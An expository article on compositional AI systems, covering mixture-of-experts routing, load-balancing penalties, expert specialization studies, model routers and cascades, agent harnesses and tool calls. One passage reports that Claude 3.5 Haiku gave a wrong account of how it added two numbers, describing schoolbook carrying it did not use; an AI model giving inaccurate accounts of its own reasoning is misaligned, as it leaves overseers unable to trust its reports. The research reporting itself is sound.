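# Compositional AI systems and human general intelligence

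## What compositional systems and general intelligence are

A compositional AI system solves a task by combining several parts, each of which does one kind of computation and can also be used in other combinations. The parts may sit inside one neural network, or they may be whole programs, as when a language model (a network that produces text piece by piece) calls a search engine and then a calculator. General intelligence is the capacity to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. In people, much of this capacity seems to come from recombining things they already know, and a compositional system might gain it the same way. Whether it does depends a good deal on how "combining" and "general" are defined, since each word has several meanings.

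### Components, routers and aggregation

There is a compact way to write such a system down, which Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, gives as

f(x) = g(r(x)).

Here x is the input, such as a sentence or an image. The router r picks which of the available components (also called modules) will handle x, and the aggregation function g combines their outputs into one result. The formula omits the step in between, where the chosen components run on x. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of the field by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), includes this step. The router gives each component a score, the components compute their outputs, and the aggregation function merges the outputs, often as a sum weighted by the scores.

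Hard routing scores each component one or zero and runs only those that score one. Soft routing gives each component a share between zero and one, with the shares adding up to one, and then adds up the outputs weighted by those shares. For example, three components might forecast tomorrow's temperature for coasts, mountains and plains, with outputs of 18, 10 and 14 degrees. A hard router that picks the coastal component returns 18 degrees, while a soft router with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 returns 12.6 + 2 + 1.4 = 16 degrees.

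Soft routing suits gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the numbers in a network in the direction that reduces error. But soft routing requires every component to run on every input. Hard routing saves that computation, but its on-off choices don't vary smoothly, as gradient descent requires. Salatiello notes that engineers therefore use other methods, such as reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Some systems don't train a router at all, because an engineer who knows in advance which component suits which task can write a rule by hand.

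What counts as a component is less clear than the notation makes it look. Salatiello calls a system modular if connections are strong within its subsystems and weak between them, and also counts the stacked layers of any deep network as a modular structure. By that definition nearly all modern AI is modular, so the term no longer distinguishes one system from another. A stricter test is whether a part still does its job when its neighbors change. A calculator passes easily, but an ordinary layer will usually fail because it has adapted during training to the particular layers above and below it.

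### Selection and composition

Selection means picking which component handles an input. Composition means feeding the output of one component into another, so that together they compute something neither computes alone. The difference matters because the two have very different limits on what they can do.

If a system only selects one component to answer each input, even a perfect router cannot help when no component gets that input right. Such a system can still outperform each of its components. For example, if one component succeeds on 60 percent of inputs and another succeeds on exactly the remaining 40 percent, a perfect router succeeds on all of them. Blending loosens the limit a little because it can produce an answer that no component gave (none of the three forecasters above said 16), but each component still works on the original input, and none builds on what another has produced.

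Composition has no such limit. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) uses six simple operations on strings of letters. One, "filter", keeps only the vowels, and another, "mode", returns the most frequent letter. Applying filter to "tattoo" gives "aoo", and applying mode to that gives "o", the most frequent vowel. Neither operation finds the most frequent vowel by itself. The order also matters, because applying mode first gives "t", and filter then leaves nothing.

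Selection can become composition if it is repeated. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes a router that selects a component, applies it, and uses the result to select the next one. Each pass through the network follows one of a very large number of possible paths. In the formula, the output of one f becomes the input of the next.

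(A warning about vocabulary: Pfeiffer and colleagues use "composition" for any way of merging a component into an existing network, including adding its numbers to the network's own or attaching extra material to the input. Only what they call function composition, where one function takes another's output, is composition in the sense used here.)

The number of possible sequences grows very fast as functions or steps are added. Six functions and six steps, with repeats allowed, give 6^6 = 46,656 sequences. A seventh function raises the number to 117,649, whereas a system that picks only one function per input would go from six options to seven. A seventh step, with the original six functions, raises the number to 279,936. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which D possible operations at each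 of T steps yield D^T tasks. Most of the optimism about composition is based on this arithmetic, since a modest number of skills seems to be enough for an enormous number of tasks.

Counting sequences overstates how many functions a system can compute, though, because different sequences can amount to the same function. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup with five steps and five options at each step, one of which is to do nothing. That makes 5^5 = 3,125 sequences but only 1,365 distinct functions, because the position of the idle steps doesn't matter. Pruthi and colleagues find less obvious cases. For example, sorting a string before taking its most frequent letter doesn't change the result, because the order of the letters doesn't affect which is most frequent. Their experiments chain between two and six functions.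 In the chains of six, each function appears exactly once, which gives 720 orderings, many of which compute the same thing as others. A test that treats every unseen ordering as a new problem may therefore include problems the model has in effect already seen.

A system may also be unable to carry out every possible sequence of its skills. Ramesh and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on single functions only. It learned the functions but not how to chain them. Adding a few example chains to the training data greatly improved its ability to do so, so the failure was not a fixed property of the network. Still, having D skills does not guarantee that a system can perform all D^T tasks.

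### Where the combining happens

Parts come together at three levels, and a single product often uses all of them at once.

The lowest level is inside a network. Many large language models contain layers with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Within a layer this is mostly selection, though the layers themselves form a chain. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a method that is closer to composition in the full sense. It applies to Guaraní, a South American language that lacks the annotated sentences needed to train a grammatical parser. The method trains one small component on Guaraní and another on parsing in general, then stacks the two inside a shared network. The resulting network can parse Guaraní, although it was not trained on that combination of language and task.

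At the next level the parts are whole models and tools, and researchers call the combination a compound AI system. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write it as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components (a document search, an image encoder, a calculator) and D the design that connects them. Their example is a research assistant that receives a question with a picture. An encoder turns the picture into numbers the model can use, a search component fetches relevant documents, and the language model works through the question, issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to run outside software and return the result. Here the language model often acts as the router by writing the name of the tool to use.

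The third level is the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the idea to an equation, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", an agentic model being one that acts in repeated steps toward a goal without a person guiding each one. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, interprets its answers, runs the tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight parts:

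- planning and the order of steps, including when to stop
- context and memory
- the interfaces to tools
- standing instructions
- sandboxing, meaning technical limits on what the agent's programs can reach
- permissions
- checks on the output and records of what happened
- the machinery that saves progress and retries failed steps

They exclude the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the environment it acts in, such as the code it edits. The boundary with the level below is blurry because the design D in a compound system partly overlaps with planning and tool interfaces in a harness.

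The harness can change results a great deal. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2 percent with one coding harness and 12 percent with another. That is roughly one task solved versus six, and the two setups may have used different amounts of computation, so the sixfold ratio is not a reliable measure of the harness's effect. The difference still counts against reading a score as a property of the model alone.

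### What "general" can mean

People who call a system general have at least three things in mind.

The simplest meaning of general intelligence is breadth, or how many different tasks a system can already do well. Another is learning efficiency, or how little a system needs to learn a new task. This is the idea behind the AI researcher François Chollet's measure of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency. The last meaning comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor that accounts for this pattern g.

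Engineers outside AI have long distinguished the range of tasks a system can do from how easily it adapts to new ones. *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) defines flexibility as both the ability to cope with a diversity of tasks and easy adaptation from one task to a related one. In manufacturing, the first is called "production flexibility", the range of part types a factory can make without major changes to its equipment, and the second "product flexibility", the ease of adding a new part to that range. A factory that makes many types of part may need months of retooling to add another, even if a small workshop that makes only a few could add one in an afternoon.

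The same split shows up in AI systems. A hard router in front of ten thousand specialist programs, each excellent at one job, would beat any human on breadth but would learn nothing when given a new job. A young child has few skills but a remarkable ability to gain more. Real systems fall between these, and where they fall depends on how much of their past experience we count. Salatiello points out that large language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which a good reader would need between 5,000 and 50,000 years to read. Measured from the start of training, the models learn very inefficiently. Yet they can pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples in the prompt, so they look quick if we count only those examples. Much of the disagreement over whether current systems learn efficiently is about how much of the earlier training to include.

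The g factor does not fit either of the other two scales well. It describes how scores vary together across a large group of test-takers, so a single system has no g, whatever it scores on an intelligence test. It also does not measure how many skills a person has. Someone with very high scores on every test may never have learned to drive, read music or speak a second language.

Composition matters more for some of these meanings than for others. It clearly helps breadth, since each new component multiplies the number of possible sequences. It may help learning, if a new task is a new arrangement of old skills and the system can find that arrangement. If the task needs an operation that no component or chain of components can perform, composition doesn't help, and the system has to learn the operation.

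### Three views

One view is that a system with enough good components, and a good way of selecting and chaining them, will have general intelligence even though no single component does. A rival view is that generality must lie in the ability to learn, so a system that cannot efficiently acquire skills its builders did not supply remains a collection of narrow abilities, however large. A third view, rooted in older arguments in cognitive science, is that neural networks lack the systematic composition that generality needs. The argument is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but nothing in a neural network's design guarantees this ability.

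Part of this disagreement is about what "general" means, but much of it is about questions that have answers. Do trained networks recombine what they have learned, or do they succeed mainly when a new combination resembles an old one? Is there a mathematical limit to how many steps a network can chain? When a better harness raises a model's score, has the model become more capable, or only the system around it? Do people themselves think by selecting and combining mental operations? Does an AI system that improves on one family of tasks also improve on others it never practiced?

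## How a single network chooses among its own parts

Engineers usually build selection into a single network with a mixture-of-experts layer, which *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes as the dominant choice for scaling up language models. A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two main steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that feed-forward network with a router and a set of experts, each of which is a feed-forward network.

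### One token, step by step

A token reaches the layer as a vector x, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and what the earlier layers have computed about its context. The router has a vector of the same length for each expert. It multiplies x by each of these vectors, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one score s_i per expert.

The router then keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one:

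g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), with the sum running over the chosen experts.

Only the chosen experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what they return:

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x).

Take a layer with four experts and k = 2, and a token whose scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Expert | Score | exp(score) | Share among all four | Weight among the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
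| B | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |

Experts A and B run, with weights of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and 0.27. If each returned a single number, say 4 from A and −2 from B, the layer would output 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 2, or about 2.4. (Some models apply softmax to all the scores before they drop any. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write the layer this way. A and B would then get 0.61 and 0.22, and the output would be a little smaller.)

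The block adds this output to the token's vector, and the router in the next layer scores the new vector from scratch. A and B run in parallel and neither receives the other's result, but both influence which experts run next and what those experts receive.

A network can use a very small share of its parts for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model of the same name that has 128 experts and uses 4 of them per token, which allows 10,668,000 possible combinations. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and activates 49 billion of them per token, or about 3 percent. The smaller has 284 billion and activates 13 billion, between 4 and 5 percent.

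### Why routers collapse

Without some correction, a router tends to send nearly every token to the same few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training, so its outputs improve and the router learns to score it higher, while the other experts barely learn. This is usually called routing collapse. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes it from the slowdown that occurs when large models spread their experts over many devices and uneven routing overloads some devices while others wait.

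The older remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form as

L = L_task + λ · n Σ_i f_i P_i,

where L_task is the ordinary prediction error, n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that went to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gave it. With four experts, one choice per token and perfectly even routing, every f and P is 0.25, and the sum multiplied by n comes to 1. If every token goes to expert A, to which the router gives an average probability of 0.7, it comes to 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8.

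Gradient descent can't use the count f because it changes in jumps, so the penalty works through P and pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to how many tokens that expert already receives. λ is hard to choose because too small a value leaves the imbalance in place, while too large a value makes the router spread tokens evenly when an uneven split would predict the text better.

A newer remedy does not change the training objective. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) adds a bias to each expert's score, lowering it if the expert received too many tokens in the previous batch and raising it if the expert received too few. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not the weights given to their outputs. Suppose expert A in the example has received so many tokens that its bias has fallen to −1.6. Its adjusted score is 0.4, below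 C's 0.5, so the router picks B and C. It then computes their weights from their original scores of 1.0 and 0.5, giving 0.62 and 0.38.

This method first appeared in DeepSeek-V3, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025). DeepSeek-V4 keeps it but brings back a slight balancing penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text.

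DeepSeek-V4 also has layers without learned routing. In the first several blocks, a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token's identity, so "bank" goes to the same experts in a text about rivers as in a text about mortgages. If a strong model can use such a crude rule, part of the benefit of these layers probably comes from simply having more parameters to divide the tokens among, regardless of how they are divided.

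### What experts specialize in

The word "expert" suggests that each sub-network handles a subject, such as law or chemistry. Some earlier studies found experts that were used more for certain subjects, while others found that routing depends mostly on individual tokens and syntax. Several studies from 2026 have tried to settle the question, and their results conflict less than they seem to.

Herbst and colleagues think experts specialize in something narrower than subjects. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it had contributed most to the network's internal state, and a language model wrote a one-sentence description of what the expert seemed to do. A second model then used the description to distinguish passages in which that expert was active from passages in which other experts were. For most experts, it scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.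 One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another continues chemical names after endings like "-amine", and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran. An expert for patents and legal documents comes closest to covering a whole subject.

These descriptions may be too neat, because the 20 strongest passages show an expert at its most distinctive and leave out much of what it usually does. Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can often interpret, to find the 20 features that best predict when the router picks a given expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert specialized in one subject, all 20 of its features would be in one group, while 20 features drawn at random would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average expert's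 features fell into 11.3 groups in one model and 10.8 in the other, which is more coherent than chance but far from a single subject.

They offer two reasons why one expert might end up handling unrelated subjects. Such subjects rarely occur in the same passage, so the expert can serve them all without much interference. The balancing penalty may also contribute. If a training batch is small, most of its text may come from a few subjects, but the penalty still pushes the router to spread those tokens over all the experts.

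Some experts seem to receive much of the routing weight whatever the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, into nine domains and compared routing across the domains in three models. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30 and 70.5 percent of the routing weight across the domains. When they excluded the committee from a single layer of one model, its share of correct answers fell from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer. They did not exclude an equal number of other experts for comparison, so the drop shows that these experts matter but not that they matter more than others.

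I would also expect the exam format to explain part of the overlap.

The study records routing mostly at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whether they are about law or biology.

How a router assigns tokens to experts also depends on the layer's position in the network. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that a router only multiplies vectors, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. A token's vector mainly reflects the token itself in early layers and more of the context in later ones. When the word "apple" appeared in an everyday text and in one about programming, the first layer of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b sent it to largely the same experts both times, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*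 (2026) reports a stronger effect in research models with very small experts, where 86 percent of the experts a token went through differed between contexts. Researchers will therefore tend to find token specialists in early layers and more sensitivity to meaning in later ones.

The most convincing reconciliation comes from looking inside the experts. Each expert combines the activity of many individual units, called neurons, into an output. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron contributes on text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code, and picked out the top 6.25 percent for each. Two samples from the same area shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, and samples from different areas shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent for random picks.

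So neurons specialize by subject, and they cluster, but those for one area sit in experts that also serve others. Depending on the model, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that were important for only one area, and the router favored those experts when text from that area came in. Format also mattered. Multiple-choice and free-form text on the same content shared only 35 percent of their top neurons on average, which supports the suspicion about the exam questions above.

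This result is awkward for a theory of intelligence built from parts. Unlike a calculator, a typical expert does bits of many jobs and shares each job with other experts, so it is hard to see what could be taken out and used elsewhere.

### Experts trained apart and joined later

Experts can be deliberately trained to be more independent. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let organizations with private data, such as hospitals, contribute to a shared model without handing the data over. Each data owner starts from the same public model and builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from that model's feed-forward network. The owner trains only one expert on the private data and keeps the other expert and the attention layers fixed. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same fixed expert, the new experts should also work with one another, even though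 they were never trained together.

The router is built the same way. Each owner trains one router vector, which starts as an average of numerical summaries of that owner's documents. The builders join the experts by stacking these vectors into one router, and they remove an expert, along with the influence of its data, by deleting its vector and parameters. One weakness is that each vector was trained against only the public expert's vector. To compensate, the builders give every new expert a negative bias, so the router picks it only if it outscores the public expert by some margin.

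Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. Over 31 tasks, the joined model improved on the public model by 41 percent in relative terms. Much of that must come from the additional data, since the public model was not trained on any of the seven sets. FlexOlmo also beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1 percent on average, which is a fairer test of the joining method. It did better, too, than a standard mixture of experts trained on the combined data with the same amount of computation. However, it saves only a modest amount of computation when used, because the largest version activates 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token.

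On some benchmarks, several experts together improved on the public model, although no single private dataset had. Of these results, this comes closest to showing parts achieving together what none achieves alone. But a benchmark contains many questions, and different experts may have helped with different ones, which would be good selection. Showing that one expert had built on another's output would require question-by-question results.

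DeepSeek-V4 also begins with separately trained specialists, in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, but these are whole models. A single model then learns to imitate them all. This final model has no separate part for each specialist, so users cannot remove the coding specialist the way a FlexOlmo user can remove the code expert.

Neural module networks, an older design, made the composition explicit. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced them in *Neural Module Networks* (2016) to answer questions about pictures. A grammatical parser turned each question into a plan for connecting small networks. To answer "What color is the dog?", one module located the dog and passed its location to another, which named the color. Each module could appear in many plans. But people had to specify the kinds of module and the rules for turning grammar into plans, which is much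 harder to do for open-ended language than for short questions about images.

### Selection without a router

Networks can also select among their own procedures without a built-in router. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two procedures in parallel. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other handles only the last digits and works like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

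The last-digit procedure passes part of the test that most experts fail, because the model uses it in other settings. The same features became active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from the volume number, which takes a similar addition. The model's own account of its method was wrong, though. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. (The tracing has limits of its own. It relies on an approximate copy of the network that is easier to read, and the researchers found it satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.)

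*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, describes a more fragmented version of the same thing. They studied arithmetic in several open models and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the score of the answers that fit it. One neuron might raise answers in a certain range, and another might raise answers with a certain remainder after division. The correct answer gets the highest score because more of these neurons raise it than any other answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from one general procedure or a table of memorized sums.

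In both cases the input determines which parts of the network are used, as a router would. A neuron that responds only to certain numbers is inactive for the rest, so different sums use different sets of neurons. This is flexible and reuses parts, but a bag of heuristics covers only the patterns learned in training. A person who understands carrying can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. A later section covers experiments designed to test whether trained networks can get beyond familiar combinations.

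### What the flexibility buys

The clearest benefit of a mixture of experts is more capacity per unit of computation. Together, the experts in a layer are roughly one very wide feed-forward network, and the router switches off most of its neurons for each token. This adds no new kind of operation but reduces the computation needed to run a network of that width, although the whole network still has to be held in memory. Some of the capacity is also dispensable. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the expert neurons from six models, the models kept 91 to 98 percent of their performance on average.

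More stored capacity seems to help most with knowledge. DeepSeek-AI reports that the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model does worse than the larger one on tests of knowledge, which it attributes to the smaller number of parameters. It also reports that the smaller model gets comparable results on reasoning when allowed to reason longer before answering, but still falls behind on the hardest tasks that require a series of actions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of stored capacity, because the larger model also uses nearly four times as many parameters per token.

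Broader knowledge is one kind of generality, so the design probably helps in that sense, but evidence that it helps a system learn unfamiliar tasks is missing. An obvious experiment would compare two models with equal training data and equal computation per token, one with routing and one without, and measure how quickly each learns a task unlike anything in training. None of the studies above did this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested how routers handle strange input by shuffling or reversing the tokens of ordinary text, and found that the routers became less confident and spread their probability more evenly over the experts. Scrambled text is a poor stand-in for a new task, but the result fits how these layers work, since a trained router can only choose among the experts it has. FlexOlmo can gain a new expert after release, but somebody first has to collect a dataset and train the expert.

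## How a system chooses models, tools and code while it works

A system made of whole models and programs is easier to extend than a single network, because an engineer can connect a new search engine or a newer model without retraining the rest. The system has to decide which part to use for each job while it works.

Computer scientists faced this kind of decision long before language models, and in 1976 John Rice described it as the algorithm selection problem. Many algorithms can sort a list, for example, but none is fastest on every list. Rice proposed measuring a few features of the input (for a list, perhaps its length and how nearly sorted it is) and finding a rule that maps those features to the algorithm expected to do best. This helps only if measuring the features takes less computation than running the algorithms, and only if the features predict which algorithm will do best,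 which is the main difficulty with language models.

### Routing between models

A router that chooses between language models treats each query as the input and each model as an algorithm. Since better models usually cost more to run, most routers weigh quality against price. For a query x, the router picks the model m with the highest value of

q(m, x) − λ c(m, x),

where q is the predicted quality of the model's answer (often the probability that it is right), c is the cost of producing it, and λ sets how much quality a dollar is worth. Suppose a small model costs $0.002 per query and a large one $0.02, and the router gives them an 80 and a 95 percent chance of answering a certain query correctly. With λ = 5, the small model's value is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 and the large model's is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the router picks the large one. With λ = 10 the values are 0.78 and 0.75, and it picks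 the small one. With λ = 0, cost doesn't count at all.

The accuracy a router can gain depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose a small model is right on 70 percent of queries, a large one is right on 90 percent, and both are right on the same 66 percent.

| Who gets it right | Share of queries | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 66% | Small |
| Only the small model | 4% | Small |
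| Only the large model | 24% | Large |
| Neither | 6% | Small (cheaper) |

A perfect router, which researchers call an oracle, would be right on 66 + 4 + 24 = 94 percent of queries. It would miss the other 6 percent because neither model answers them correctly. Its average cost would be 0.76 × $0.002 + 0.24 × $0.02, or about $0.0063 per query. Compared with always using the large model, it would be four percentage points more accurate at less than a third of the price.

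Most of the benefit in this example comes from lower cost. The gain in accuracy comes entirely from the 4 percent of queries that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong, which are hard to identify in advance.

A cascade reduces the need for prediction. It runs the small model first, checks the answer, and passes the query to the large model only if the answer looks wrong. With a perfect checker, a cascade would also reach 94 percent here, at $0.002 + 0.30 × $0.02 = $0.008 per query. But if the checker accepted a random fifth of the small model's wrong answers, accuracy would fall to about 89 percent, slightly below the large model's accuracy alone.

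FrugalGPT (2023) was an early cascade of this kind. RouteLLM (2024) instead trained a router to choose between a strong and a weak model before either answered, using records of which answers people preferred. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provided more than 405,000 recorded model outputs so that developers could compare routers without running the models again.

Routing reached a mass audience in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. The choice was based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router malfunctioned on launch day, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was, and within about a week OpenAI let users choose manually between fast and slow modes again. In December 2025 it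 stopped routing automatically for users on the free and cheapest paid plans, who then got the fast model unless they asked for the slower one.

The formula above leaves out waiting time, which matters a lot in a chat. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two models that had similar accuracy and cost on a tool-use benchmark, but one took an estimated 262 seconds to respond and the other 32. They knew of no routing method that explicitly balanced accuracy, cost and speed.

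### How well routers choose

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 queries from 44 subject categories. They ran 42 models on every query and counted a query as hard if at most four models got it right. Most routers answered about nine in ten easy queries correctly but fewer than one in ten hard ones, and every router fell short of the oracle.

GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 74.0 percent, and cost $14.02 per 1,000 queries. Microsoft's Azure router scored 68.1 percent but cost only $0.54. Lu and colleagues count GPT-5 as a router, but its score matches the one they list for GPT-5 as a single model, so its lead is probably due more to the model than to routing. The routers also chose from different sets of models, which makes it hard to separate the quality of their choices from the quality of the models available to them.

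Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving nearly all their routers the same models. In a test with 13 leading models, GPT-5 was the strongest single model. The best router beat it by up to 4 percent in relative terms, or matched it while cutting costs by up to 31.7 percent. Several other routers did worse than sending every query to GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7 percent less accurate, but unlike the others, it had to use its own set of models.

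In a second test, with 20 small models, the leading methods performed about equally well. Some train neural networks, while another groups similar queries and looks up which model has done best on each group. All of them came close to a rule that sends every query in a dataset to the model with the highest score on that dataset. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a larger comparison of 21 methods on five benchmarks, found a similar pattern. It concludes that routers learn roughly which models are good at what, but struggle to predict which one will succeed on an individual hard query. More training data and larger text encoders helped only a little.

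A router that recognizes the type of task may already capture most of the possible gain from choosing among models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) examines 294 items that every model in its pool had answered. In one run, an oracle that picks the best model for each item got 31 more items right than the best single model. Choosing the best model for each type of task recovered 19 of those 31, or 21 of 29 when the analysis took a second run into account. These figures are somewhat too high, because the study picked the best model for each type using the same items on which it counted the gains.

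The remaining queries are mostly ones that very few models can answer. On the 410 queries in Li and colleagues' test set that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, two of the leading routers got 24.6 and 23.2 percent right. Choosing a model at random would get at most 15 percent, so the routers have learned something, but they still choose a model that answers wrongly about three times out of four.

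Some of these misses may be impossible to avoid. If ten models guess independently on a four-option question that none of them understands, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 percent. The oracle is counted as right on nearly all such questions, while no actual router could expect to get more than 25 percent right. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues more generally that an oracle's lead proves only that the pool contains the right answers, not that any rule could find them before the models answer. Researchers could check how much of the lead is luck by asking each model the same question several times. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) says that routing studies have generally not done this because of the expense.

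For general intelligence, the more important test is how routers do on tasks unlike those they trained on. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests this on three unfamiliar benchmarks covering programming, common sense and multi-step questions. Always using the largest model gave an average score of 64.5, while two established routers scored only 44.6 and 52.5. The paper's own router scored 66.1, but it beat the largest model on only one of the three benchmarks. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, none of the routers compared on unfamiliar data outperformed the best single model when cost didn't count.

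How well a router works depends on how familiar the task is. *LLM Router* (2026) trains six routers on science and engineering questions and tests them on humanities and social science questions from the same exam. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 points lower than when they were trained on the full range of subjects. The router that did best with the full training lost the most. *SeLMRoute* (2026) likewise finds that queries are harder to route when their entire domain is missing from training than when only their dataset is missing.

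*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) shows that a router can choose correctly most of the time without having learned much. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3 percent of the queries, and the trained routers almost always picked it. They relied mainly on the length of the query. On medical exam questions, the share of correct choices fell from 78.7 to 39.2 percent. The routers sent 621 queries to a model that was too weak and only one to a model stronger than necessary.

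A system can handle new models more easily than new tasks, provided somebody tests the models first. *R2-Router* (2026) adds five unseen models to a pool of six and builds a profile of each from its errors on validation questions. The router could then use the larger pool without having trained on the new models. Managers assess new employees in roughly the same way, and the method works only as far as the trial tasks resemble the real ones.

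A routed system seems to get most of its breadth from its strongest model. Routing lowers the cost of that breadth and extends it slightly on familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar ones, the safest rule so far is often to ignore the router and use the best model available. That may change if routers get better evidence. *The Routing Plateau* suggests letting a model begin its answer, then using the partial output or the model's confidence to decide whether to switch, which brings back part of the idea behind cascades.

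### Calling a tool

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant, a language model with access to tools, whether order 4471 will arrive before Friday. The exchange between the model and the harness (the software around it) goes roughly as follows.

1. The harness gives the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's name, a short description and the arguments it takes. One tool looks up an order by its number. Another estimates a delivery date from a carrier, a postcode and a dispatch date.
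2. The model decides whether it needs a tool and, if so, which one. Here it picks the order lookup.
3. It writes a structured request with the tool's name and the argument 4471.
4. The harness checks the request and runs the program. The model itself runs nothing.
5. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads, in this case a carrier, a postcode and the information that the parcel left on Tuesday.
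6. The model reads everything so far and decides what to do next. It calls the delivery estimator with the three values it has just received, gets "Thursday", and tells the customer yes.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop in three short equations:

a_t = π(h_t), o_t = E(a_t), h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t).

Here h_t is the history at step t, π is the model's way of choosing an action, a_t is the tool call, E is the environment that runs it, and o_t is the result. The symbol ⊕ means the harness appends the call and its result to the history. The model chooses its next action based on the updated history, so a surprising result can change the plan.

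This is composition in the full sense, because the second tool needs values that only the first could supply. Unlike with neural module networks, nobody has to specify in advance that an order lookup comes before a delivery estimate. The model works out the sequence from the tools' descriptions, so it can include a new tool in a working sequence as soon as someone has described it.

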